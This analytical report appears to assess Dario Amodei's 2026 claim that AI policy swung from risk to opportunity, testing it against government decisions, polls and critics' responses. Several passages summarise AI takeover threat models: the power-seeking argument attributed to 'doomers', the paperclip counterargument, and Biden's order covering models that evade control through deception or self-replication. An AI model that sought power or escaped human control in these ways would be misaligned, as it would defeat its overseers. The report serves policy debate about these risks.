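# Amodei's claim that AI politics swung from alarm about risk to pursuit of opportunity

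## What Amodei wrote about the swing in AI politics

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models. In January 2026 he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the dangers of advanced AI. In a single paragraph near the beginning, he wrote that some of the least sensible people in the debate about AI risk had become its most prominent voices during 2023 and 2024. He called a backlash inevitable and wrote that by 2025–26 the pendulum had swung, so that the opportunities of AI, rather than its risks, were driving many political decisions. This statement is called the pendulum claim in this report.

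Amodei has a doctorate in biophysics and was vice president of research at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. He and his sister Daniela left in 2021 to co-found Anthropic, according to EDRM's *Dario Amodei’s Essay on AI, ‘Machines of Loving Grace’*. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier, in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (2026), attributes the departure to a fear that OpenAI did not take the downsides of AI seriously enough.

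In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, Amodei described what might happen if everything went right with "powerful AI", his term for AI that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields and can work on its own for days or weeks. He guessed that such systems could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years. The January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, repeats the definition and turns to the dangers: AI systems that turn on people, terrorists who use AI to kill on a large scale, rulers or companies that use it to seize power, mass unemployment, and unforeseen side effects. Amodei thought powerful AI might be only one or two years away.

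Amodei has a commercial stake in this debate. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, called the essay as much a "novella-length marketing message" as a prophecy, because the safety work Amodei recommends has also made Claude more reliable, which business customers pay for. Kahn did not think Amodei was insincere. The columnist John Herrman, in QOSHE's *The New Politics of the AI Apocalypse* (2026), gave Anthropic's reported valuation as around $350 billion. The pendulum claim suits the company because Amodei faults both alarmists and complacent politicians, leaving Anthropic the sober position between them.

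### Doomers, accelerationists and "doomerism"

"Doomer" is a usually unfriendly label for someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe. An accelerationist wants companies to develop AI quickly and with few legal limits. Amodei complained in 2024 that his interest in risk led some to take him for a doomer who thinks AI will be "mostly bad or dangerous", and he rejected the description. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, nonetheless placed him among the "doomers" and "committed leftists", as Herrman recounts in the column on QOSHE. Herrman thought that American party politics had forced such labels on the heads of AI companies. In his account, Elon Musk and perhaps Mark Zuckerberg were the accelerationists on Donald Trump's side, although all the company heads were competing with one another and spending as much as they could raise.

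Amodei defines doomerism in a narrow and a broad sense. The narrow sense is the belief that doom is inevitable, which he calls both false and self-fulfilling. The broad sense is thinking about AI risks "in a quasi-religious way". He had already warned in *Machines of Loving Grace* against treating the benefits of AI as a prophecy of salvation, and he adds in his first footnote that prophecies of doom are just as unhelpful for dealing with the real world.

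Later in the essay he ties the word to a specific argument, which he says many doomers accept. According to this argument, developers train an AI system on a great variety of tasks, and gaining power helps with nearly all of them. The system therefore learns to seek power in general, and once it is capable enough it takes control from humanity. Amodei objects that doomers mistake "a vague conceptual argument" for proof. He says that models in practice pick up many humanlike motives from the text they learn from, rather than pursuing one narrow goal. He still holds a milder version of the worry, that training can go wrong in many strange ways and some of the resulting behaviour will be persistent and destructive. In a very capable system, he writes, that is "a recipe for existential danger". He therefore agrees with the doomers that AI could destroy humanity, but objects to their certainty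 and manner.

That makes the broad sense of the word hard to apply. A reader can check whether someone has called doom inevitable, but calling someone "quasi-religious" is a judgment about tone. Frazier uses the word very broadly. His complaints about doomerism include lawmakers who ask about the immediate disappearance of entire jobs, though Amodei himself expects AI to disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, considers the word a slur.

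### The six claims

After the definition, Amodei's paragraph contains six claims, in this order.

1. The least sensible voices became prominent in 2023–24. Amodei first grants that many people have thought soberly about AI risk for years. But at the peak of worry, he writes, "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top", often through sensationalist social media accounts. He offers this as "my impression".

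2. Their language and demands made a backlash inevitable. These people sounded like religion or science fiction, in his account, and wanted extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. His next sentence is that a backlash was clearly inevitable "even then". There is no "because" between the two sentences. The causal link rests on their order, and on a remark further down that an attitude of "no action is too extreme" simply leads to backlash.

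3. The issue would become "culturally polarized and therefore gridlocked". Amodei presents this as something an observer could already see coming in 2023–24. He does not say how far it had come true by 2026.

4. By 2025–26, "AI opportunity, not AI risk, is driving many political decisions". This is the swing itself.

5. The swing is unfortunate, because real danger was considerably closer in 2026 than in 2023. The technology, he writes, "doesn't care about what is fashionable". Behind this stands his account of progress: three years earlier AI had struggled with elementary school arithmetic, and by January 2026 some of the strongest engineers he knew were handing it almost all their coding.

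6. People should therefore discuss and address the risks in a way that is "sober, fact-based, and well equipped to survive changing tides".

Someone could accept several of these claims and reject the others. Politicians might have turned towards opportunity for reasons unrelated to alarmists on social media, and Amodei gives one himself. Near the end of the essay, he writes that AI stands to earn "literally trillions of dollars per year", so much that even the simplest restraints are hard to impose. He calls this a trap. Money on that scale would have drawn governments towards opportunity even if the warnings about risk had been more polite, and Amodei doesn't say how much of the swing he attributes to each cause.

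### Policymakers and the public

In a footnote to the sentence on backlash, Amodei wrote that Anthropic aims to stay consistent through such changes. He said the company "cautiously advocated for a judicious and evidence-based approach" when talk of AI risk was politically popular, and continues to do so now that such talk is unpopular. In an earlier statement on American AI leadership, he had put the principle more briefly as "policy over politics" and warmly agreed with Vice President JD Vance's recent comments on AI.

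A few paragraphs after the pendulum claim, Amodei criticizes politicians more bluntly. He writes that it would be absurd to shrug off the arrival of powerful AI, yet many American policymakers appear to do so, and a few even "deny the existence of any AI risks". In a footnote, he adds that the public does seem very concerned about AI. He thinks people are right to worry about jobs but wrong to worry about AI's water use. This "backlash" gives him hope, though it had not yet changed policy.

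In the pendulum claim, "backlash" means a political reaction against people who warn about AI risk, while in the footnote it means a public reaction against AI. Amodei is describing a change among people who hold office in the pendulum claim. When he calls talk of risk "politically unpopular", he must mean unpopular with them, because he also says that voters are worried.

### How paraphrases changed the claim

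The paragraph on doomerism gives few details. Amodei names no alarmist or organisation, although elsewhere in the essay he names the AI researcher Yann LeCun as someone who, as he understands it, thinks AI cannot go rogue. He mentions no law, vote, speech or poll to show that politics moved. The online version has links elsewhere, such as to his co-founders' research on how AI improves with scale, but none in this paragraph. He is also cautious about quantities, writing of "some" of the least sensible voices and "many" political decisions.

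Several reports of the essay dropped that caution. Frazier described policy discussion as swinging from "an excessive focus on risks" to "an inflated celebration" of benefits. Amodei, however, objected to the quality of some voices and never said that risk had received too much attention. He also did not call the benefits inflated, and in *Machines of Loving Grace* he held that most people underestimate them. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026) has him saying that the newer focus on opportunity "ignores many of the threats". That wording is not in the paragraph, but it fairly summarizes his later remark about policymakers who shrug.

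Other parts of the essay also support a stronger reading. Amodei criticises the US government's "extreme anti-regulatory policies on AI" and reports that American policymakers have "largely" rejected even export controls on chips and judicious regulation. But he also celebrates two state laws, which counts against a total swing. His remarks about many federal politicians therefore give some support to the paraphrase that politics went from obsession with doom to ignoring risk altogether, but his remarks about the states and the public give none.

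Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), based on a copy Amodei shared before publication, made a different error. In its account, he worries that government, tech companies "and the public" are vastly underestimating the danger. He does want to "jolt people awake", and he lists citizens among those he still has to convince. But the footnote on public concern is hard to reconcile with the idea that the public sees little to fear.

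### From "changing tides" to "surgical" rules

Amodei wants an approach that outlasts political fashion, so he advises governments to "intervene as surgically as possible". He considers voluntary safety measures by companies an easy decision. He thinks government action is also necessary, but different in kind, because it can destroy economic value and coerce people who doubt the risks and may turn out to be right. He also warns that rules for a fast-moving technology tend to backfire. In a footnote, he admits that Anthropic had this problem with its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety rules it imposed on itself, in which it repeatedly drew lines that seemed important beforehand and silly afterwards. He therefore wants laws to be simple, avoid collateral damage and "impose the least burden necessary to get the job done".

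For the time being, Amodei wanted transparency laws that make AI developers disclose safety procedures, tests and serious incidents but don't require approval before release. He cited California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which Anthropic supported and which both exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He also wanted export controls to keep advanced chips from China. Quartz described the package as "designed to buy time rather than freeze progress". The disclosures were meant to produce evidence as well. Amodei would accept much stronger rules if there were signs of imminent, concrete danger specific enough to legislate on, but he allows that an honest search might instead find a lack of danger.

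Amodei makes two arguments for restraint in regulating AI. The first is that nobody yet knows which rules would work, so regulation should start small and change as people learn. This would hold even if no backlash had ever occurred. The second is that restraint helps regulation survive politically, because overreach provokes a backlash. This argument depends on his claim that AI politics swung from alarm about risk to pursuit of opportunity, since his main example of such a backlash is the reaction to the alarmists of 2023–24. His own evidence for the second argument is mixed, because by his account Washington mostly rejected Anthropic's proposals even though they were deliberately modest.

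Amodei's call for restraint also appealed to people who want less regulation than he does. Frazier welcomed the essay as a rebuke to state legislators. He cited bills in Utah and Washington that would make AI companion apps remind users, in some cases every hour, that they are using one. He wanted laws that expire unless lawmakers renew them, and "permissionless innovation" for most ordinary AI. He pointed out that startups dispute whether revenue thresholds spare them the cost of compliance.

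In January Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", though he thought export controls might make a slight moderation possible. In June 2026 he published another essay alongside an Anthropic proposal for a law on testing the most capable models. By September, however, he was proposing that AI companies slow their most advanced research, a plan that Olson (2026) judged insufficient in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*.

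## Whether government decisions moved from risk to opportunity, 2023 to January 2026

Amodei's statement that opportunity was driving many political decisions by 2025–26 is the part of the pendulum claim that is easiest to check against public records. This section gives the most weight to orders, laws and votes, because government decisions can move differently from media attention, politicians' language and public opinion. For example, officials may keep testing models for risks after newspapers lose interest, and a government may deregulate while its voters grow more worried.

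The table compares twelve decisions or pairs of decisions with an account in which risk drove policy in 2023–24 and opportunity drove it afterwards.

| Date | Decision | Stated purpose | Fits the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs an executive order on AI | Govern AI "safely and responsibly" and keep American leadership | Yes, though opportunity features too |
| 1–2 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU agree the Bletchley Declaration | Understand and manage the risks of the most capable models | Yes |
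| November 2023 | The UK and US announce AI safety institutes | Test advanced models and develop standards | Yes |
| 29 September 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047 | Avoid regulating models by size and cost alone | No |
| 20–23 January 2025 | President Trump revokes Biden's order and signs his own | "Global AI dominance" | Yes |
| 10–11 February 2025 | The US declines to sign the Paris summit declaration | Avoid "excessive regulation" | Yes |
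| 14 February and 3 June 2025 | The UK and US rename their institutes | UK: security and crime; US: innovation and security | Partly |
| 1 July 2025 | The Senate rejects a moratorium on state AI laws, 99–1 | Leave states free to regulate | No |
| 23 July 2025 | Trump publishes the AI Action Plan | Win the AI race | Mostly |
| September and December 2025 | California enacts SB 53 and New York the RAISE Act | Make developers disclose safety measures and incidents | No |
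| 11 December 2025 | Trump signs an order against state AI laws | One national policy with minimal burdens | Yes |
| December 2025 – January 2026 | The US loosens limits on chip sales to China | Support American jobs and manufacturing | Yes |

### Risk policy in 2023 and 2024

Joe Biden opened *Executive Order 14110* (2023) by writing that AI has "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril". The first of the order's eight principles was safety, but the others covered innovation and competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI and American leadership abroad.

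The strictest part of Biden's order applied to the most powerful models. It told the Commerce Department to make their developers report training plans, how they protected model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately look for dangerous behaviour. Until the department chose its own threshold, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The order's definition of a risky model included one that could escape human control through deception, and companies had to report tests for self-replication. Federal policy therefore covered concerns that many people would have called science fiction. However, these provisions gave officials no power to block a release. The department described its tools as "reporting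 requirements and voluntary measures" in *Department of Commerce to Undertake Key Responsibilities in Historic Artificial Intelligence Executive Order*.

Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, used stronger language about risk but did less to regulate it. In a speech on 26 October 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, he quoted a statement by AI experts that put the risk of extinction beside pandemics and nuclear war. He then told listeners not to lose sleep over it, said he did not want to be alarmist, and noted that some experts thought it would never happen. He chose "not to rush to regulate", partly because he doubted that anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. The spending he listed also favoured opportunity. He had put £100 million into a taskforce on AI safety, against almost £1 billion for a supercomputer, £2.5 billion for quantum computers and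 £100 million for AI in medicine.

A week later Sunak hosted the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The United States and China both signed it. But it opened with AI's "enormous global opportunities" and recommended a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. The signatories agreed to share research and keep meeting, but took on no binding duties.

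The new institutes were also more modest than their publicity suggested. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute the job of testing models before and after release, for risks ranging from bias to "humanity losing control of AI completely". The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic welcomed it in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. But the testing agreement was voluntary, as Bracknell News reported from the summit. Sunak thought binding requirements would probably become necessary, and wanted to move quickly without laws in the meantime. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced in *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023) that the American institute would write standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and provide places to run tests.

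California came closest to a binding law on catastrophic risk. SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Newsom objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

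The EU's AI Act, a binding and comprehensive law that took effect in August 2024, was the large exception to this pattern of light measures. But the European Commission had proposed it in 2021, well before the peak of worry that Amodei describes, and much of it deals with everyday uses such as hiring and credit.

Fear of catastrophe never dominated policy in 2023–24, even though heads of government discussed extinction in public. Risk was higher on the agenda than it had been before or would be in Washington in 2025, and this led to new institutions but hardly any new power to stop a dangerous model. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in mid-2026 that over "the last few years" it had been hard to persuade most policymakers of anything but a laissez-faire attitude. That fits awkwardly with his image of a pendulum. If most policymakers favoured laissez-faire throughout, the swing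 was mainly in what leaders talked about and how much they would spend on preparing for risk.

### Washington turns to opportunity in 2025

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as he confirmed to Congress in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). The revocation alone is weak evidence of his position on AI, because it was part of a long list of cancelled Biden policies. In the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), Trump justified the whole list by attacking diversity programmes, open borders and inflation.

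Trump's own AI order, issued three days later, is better evidence. *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, competitiveness and national security. Trump told officials to review everything done under Biden's order, suspend or rescind anything that obstructed the new policy, and write an action plan within 180 days. The word "risk" does not appear in Trump's order, and "safe" appears only where it cites the title of Biden's order. The opening section of Biden's order had called for mitigating AI's "substantial risks".

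Vice President JD Vance made the same case at the next major summit, in Paris in February. He told the audience that he had not come to discuss AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago", and said, "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity" (*JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He promised that American AI would remain the world's standard, warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and pledged to keep AI free of ideological bias and good for workers. Amodei's later contrast between opportunity and risk closely resembles Vance's. *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) quotes Vance's qualification that his emphasis did not mean that all safety concerns "go out the window".

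The United States then declined to sign the summit's declaration supporting safe, open and sustainable AI. Adamson and Madhani (2025), in *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'*, reported that more than 60 nations, including China, signed it. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *The Paris AI Summit*, put the number at 57 states and other bodies. Britain also refused, but partly for the opposite reason, as its government thought the text did too little about national security.

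The change of tone went beyond the Americans. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, defended the AI Act in Paris but promised to cut red tape, and announced that a European investment programme had reached €200 billion. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, leaders preferred to talk about accelerating AI, and many groups that had been enthusiastic about Bletchley were extremely disappointed. Tasioulas and his co-authors, all Oxford scholars, also called the summit a missed opportunity, but welcomed the move away from Bletchley's focus on existential threats. A drop in talk about catastrophe can therefore please people who want more regulation of AI, so it is a poor measure of how much governments care about harm in general.

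Amodei noticed the shift at the time. In a statement on the Anthropic website, he called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity" and asked for more attention to keeping democracies ahead in AI, security risks, and economic disruption. He wanted governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans and to help measure dangers such as cyberattacks and AI systems that act on their own. He did not blame alarmists for the summit's direction.

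### The two renamed institutes

Three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the institute would no longer look at bias or freedom of speech and would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he also said that the institute's work "won't change". The announcement did promote opportunity, since it included an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. But the change is hard to describe as a move from risk to opportunity, because Britain dropped mostly social harms and kept the severe risks. Ten days after the renaming, a minister told Parliament, in a debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), that the institute was critical to dealing with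 risks that might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

The American renaming in June supports Amodei's claim better. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI would resist "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign rules on American technology and continue testing models, under voluntary agreements, for "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Lutnick did not mention loss of human control, which Biden's order had covered.

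Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) saw the new name as a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability to "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all". MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the "core mission" continuing under another name, with support from both parties. MacKenzie is more accurate about the testing work, since an agency that tests for biological weapons is still working on risk. But Carvao better describes the reasons given for that work, which the agency's minister felt he had to present in 2025 as help for industry.

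### The action plan, chips and state laws

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 likewise aimed at opportunity but included real measures to address risk. He titled it *Winning the Race* and organised it around faster innovation, new infrastructure such as data centres, and American influence abroad. He told agencies to remove regulations that hindered AI and to consider withholding AI-related funding from states with burdensome rules. He also directed CAISI to evaluate the most advanced models for national security risks, called for research into how AI systems work internally and how to control them, and wanted closer screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

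Export policy moved more sharply. Since 2022 the United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, mainly to keep them from the Chinese military. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip, much stronger than anything it could previously ship there, to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25 per cent. In January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its presumption of refusal for such chips with a case-by-case review. Trump argued that the sales would support American jobs and manufacturing. The Commerce Department had similarly said that letting companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips would promote "American AI dominance". Export controls were one of the few risk measures that had constrained anyone, so their loosening is strong evidence for Amodei's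 claim.

On 11 December Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. He asked for a national law that would override state AI laws except on certain subjects, including child safety. The order could not strike down any state law by itself, and Trump issued it only after Congress had refused to override the state laws.

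### Congress and the states resist

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version tied the ban to federal broadband funding. On 1 July senators voted 99–1 to remove the ban.

The margin exaggerates the opposition to the ban, since Ted Cruz, its main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it once a compromise had collapsed. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who proposed the removal, wanted to protect children and musicians from misuse of AI, and catastrophe was not the chief concern behind the vote. The vote is still a serious exception to Amodei's claim, because Congress refused to put AI's growth ahead of rules about its harms in the clearest test of whether it would.

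State legislators also went on to regulate catastrophic risk. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act in December, days after Trump's order. It imposes similar duties but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

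SB 53 and the RAISE Act increased the regulation of risk, though both were weaker than their supporters had first sought. In 2024 California had no law of this kind, and by January 2026 California and New York, which have two of the largest state economies in the country, had each enacted one. SB 53 has neither SB 1047's shutdown requirement nor its ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, and Hochul had the RAISE Act rewritten to resemble SB 53. A sceptic could therefore say that the pursuit of opportunity shaped even the safety laws of 2025.

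### What politicians and the public were saying

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar who welcomed Amodei's essay in January 2026, disputed that the mood in Congress had changed much. He had testified before congressional committees and reported "numerous questions from lawmakers across the political spectrum" that repeated exaggerated fears, such as the immediate end of entire jobs. This is one witness's recollection, and he favours lighter regulation, so he may be quick to call a fear exaggerated. Fear of unemployment is also different from fear of extinction. But he heard the questions himself, and his account is consistent with the 99–1 vote. Members of Congress were worried about AI in 2025, mostly about harms their constituents could picture.

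Separate counts of risk words and opportunity words in news stories and congressional speeches would be better evidence than a recollection. The best-known count, in Stanford University's *AI Index*, includes every mention of AI by legislators, whether they are discussing killer robots or data-centre jobs. It rose by about a fifth across 75 countries in 2024, which is compatible with a swing in either direction.

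Americans' concern about AI rose sharply in the months after ChatGPT's release and stayed high while the White House changed course. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 37 per cent in November 2021 and 38 per cent in December 2022. It rose to 52 per cent in August 2023, then stood at 51 per cent in August 2024 and 50 per cent in June 2025. The share who were more excited was 10 per cent in both 2023 and 2025.

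In Gallup's surveys with Bentley University, 40 per cent of Americans said in 2023 that AI does more harm than good. The figure fell to 31 per cent in 2024 and stayed there in 2025, with most people saying AI does equal amounts of harm and good. This measure of public alarm therefore eased before Trump returned to office, not during the year of his largest policy changes. When Gallup asked people to choose in spring 2025, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 per cent preferred faster development with fewer rules.

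### The version of the claim that holds

Amodei's sentence is accurate for the White House. From January 2025 to January 2026, Trump and his officials gave growth, competition with China and freedom from regulation as the main reasons for most of their AI decisions, and they cancelled or relaxed several measures meant to reduce risk. His word "many" allows for exceptions, and there were large ones. Congress protected state AI laws, two big states passed new ones on catastrophic risk, and British and American government scientists continued to test models for dangerous abilities. The pendulum metaphor is less accurate because it implies an earlier extreme, whereas governments in 2023–24 had tried to pursue safety and opportunity together, mostly by voluntary means. The American executive then moved decisively towards opportunity, but most of the public did not follow.

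## Whether alarmist voices caused the backlash

The Trump administration turned towards pursuing opportunity after two years of public alarm about AI, but that order of events does not show that the alarm caused the turn. Amodei thinks it did. He names no alarmists, though, so readers have to guess whom he meant before judging whether those people caused it.

### Whom Amodei may have had in mind

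The most likely candidates are two texts from March 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, asked AI companies to immediately stop training any system more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 earlier that month. The letter called for a public and verifiable pause that included all the key companies, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree to one quickly, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories, among them Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies. Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists who developed modern AI, also signed, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023).

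Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has warned about AI for two decades, wrote in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), an article for TIME magazine, that he had not signed the letter because it understated the danger and asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, which governments would enforce by bombing data centres if necessary. He also wrote that nuclear powers should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent such runs. When members of the Effective Altruism Forum discussed the article, one pointed out that it had come up at a White House press briefing. Another was appalled that a prominent member of their community wanted governments to commit to pre-emptive strikes, even against nuclear powers. The article therefore put off at least some people who already took AI risk seriously.

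Yudkowsky's article fits Amodei's description much better than the pause letter does. The letter warned of "nonhuman minds" that might replace humanity, which many readers would call science fiction. But it did not ask companies to stop all AI development, and its demand was based partly on OpenAI's own statement that the most advanced labs might at some point need to limit how fast they increased computing power. By the autumn of 2026, Amodei himself was asking companies to slow down. Neither text came from a sensationalist social media account, so Amodei may have had other people in mind.

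Amodei can't have objected to frightening statements as such, because in May 2023 he signed the statement on extinction that Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, later quoted before the Bletchley summit. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety published it, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it too, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*. Amodei's complaint must therefore be about tone and about demands that went beyond the evidence.

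### How alarm could produce a backlash

Alarmist voices could plausibly cause a backlash. A politician who first hears about AI risk from someone who wants to bomb data centres may decide that only cranks worry about it. Opponents can quote the extreme demand whenever anyone proposes a modest law, and moderate supporters may keep quiet to avoid the association. If one party then starts mocking the cause, its members have a reason to oppose it regardless of its merits.

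The backlash had partly begun by June 2023, when the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published an essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He called the AI risk movement a "cult" and dismissed the idea that AI would decide to kill people as a category error. That supports Amodei's remark that a backlash was clearly coming "even then". But Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, and he argued that AI would improve nearly everything people care about. He therefore had reason to oppose new restrictions whatever tone their advocates took.

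### Objections from people more worried than Amodei

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls Amodei's explanation a "false narrative". He blames the backlash mainly on a coordinated effort by powerful economic interests. He considers their language far more sensational and quasi-religious than that of the people they attack, and cites Andreessen's description of AI as the "Philosopher's Stone". He also points out that Amodei opened an essay criticizing science-fiction language with a scene from Carl Sagan's *Contact*.

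Mowshowitz's other explanation is the passage of time. People had heard that AI might kill everyone, nobody had died yet, and many concluded that the warnings were overblown, as he thinks they have with nuclear war. This explanation is easier to reconcile with Amodei's view than Mowshowitz allows. Warnings that sound certain and immediate lose the most credibility as time passes, so more careful warnings might have held up better.

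Mowshowitz also concedes some overreach. He considers the pause letter a mistake and said so in 2023. He thinks several proposed laws set their thresholds for computing power so low that they would have covered models too weak to justify the rules. But he argues that every important political movement includes people who go too far, and that most people working on AI risk have been "extraordinarily restrained". He sees a drawback to that restraint, because people who would rather not hear a warning can ignore a mild one. He complains that Amodei writes of "autonomy risks" instead of saying that AI might take over and kill everyone.

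Other critics were more concerned with how Amodei described his opponents. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected to labels such as "quasi-religious" and thought Amodei had not engaged with the actual arguments. Harlan Stewart of MIRI accused him of painting critics as "crazy weirdos" while keeping "plausible deniability" by never saying which critics he meant. Stewart also thought Amodei had reversed the burden of proof by faulting pessimists for lacking definitive proof that AI will destroy the world. In his view, a company building a technology that might do so should have to show that it won't.

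Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, said that Amodei had attributed to pessimists a position they do not hold, although they had published a book explaining their view. Amodei wrote that their argument assumes an AI system obsessed with a single narrow goal. Yudkowsky answers that the number of goals makes no difference. He and his colleagues often used the example of an AI system that wants only to make paperclips, because one goal is simpler to explain. Power would still help a system that wanted paperclips and staples, or a hundred different things, to get them. If that is the pessimists' argument, Amodei's observation that today's models have many humanlike motives does not refute it by itself. He would also need to show that those motives will keep a much more capable system from seeking power.

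These objections weaken Amodei's claim that the prominent voices were the least sensible. They count less against his claim that those voices caused the backlash, because even a sound argument can put voters off, and politicians can believe an unfair description of a movement.

One of Greenblatt's points does bear on what caused the backlash. He wanted Amodei to separate what a reasonable government should do from what is achievable with so little political will. He guessed that Amodei would support very strong government action if there were enough political will, because the risk of a backlash would then be lower. If Greenblatt is right, some demands that Amodei calls extreme are extreme mostly because they are unpopular, and advising everyone to avoid them helps keep them unpopular.

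A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, was gentler. The commenter was glad that Amodei had written the essay and put autonomy risks early in it, and agreed that some people have an apocalyptic manner worth criticising. But the commenter thought Amodei had conflated this manner with the ordinary belief that AI is quite likely to do massive harm, and suspected him of trying to make Anthropic look like the reasonable middle. The commenter also wanted him to criticise people who expect salvation from AI, which he had done in his first footnote. The complaint about conflation is fair, because someone can calmly calculate a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe or preach about a 1 per cent chance.

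### The accelerationist account

People who want fewer limits on AI explain the backlash differently. They say the warnings were wrong or self-interested and deserved to fail. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" in pursuit of regulatory capture, in which a company shapes regulation to suit itself. By his account, Anthropic frightens the government into passing rules that only large companies can afford to follow, which eliminates its smaller competitors. 404 Media reported that he also accused the company of an agenda to "backdoor Woke AI" through Democratic states like California. Amodei answered within days, complaining in a statement quoted by Fortune (2025) of "a recent uptick in inaccurate claims" about Anthropic's policies.

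Andreessen and Sacks made these charges before Amodei published his essay in January 2026, but the charges are still evidence of what opponents of AI regulation objected to. Andreessen attacked the believers, much as Amodei later did. Sacks attacked Anthropic, even though it had asked for little more than disclosure and had avoided the language Amodei complains about. Amodei could answer that the alarmists had already ruined the reputation of everyone who mentions AI risk, but Sacks is at least as likely to have opposed the rules themselves.

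Frazier, who also prefers light regulation, approved of the passage. He repeated the advice to avoid doomerism and hoped to leave behind an era of "doomer-driven reactionary laws". But he wrote that Congress had not taken the advice. If members of both parties were still repeating exaggerated fears to him, the alarmists had not lost their audience in Congress.

### Other causes and their timing

Politicians first responded to the alarm of 2023 by doing more about risk. Within eight months of the pause letter, Biden had signed his executive order, Sunak had held his summit, and both governments had announced safety institutes. Some governments already preferred light regulation before any backlash could have started. On the day newspapers reported the letter, the British government published a paper promising to "avoid heavy-handed legislation which could stifle innovation", as The Philadelphia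 Inquirer noted.

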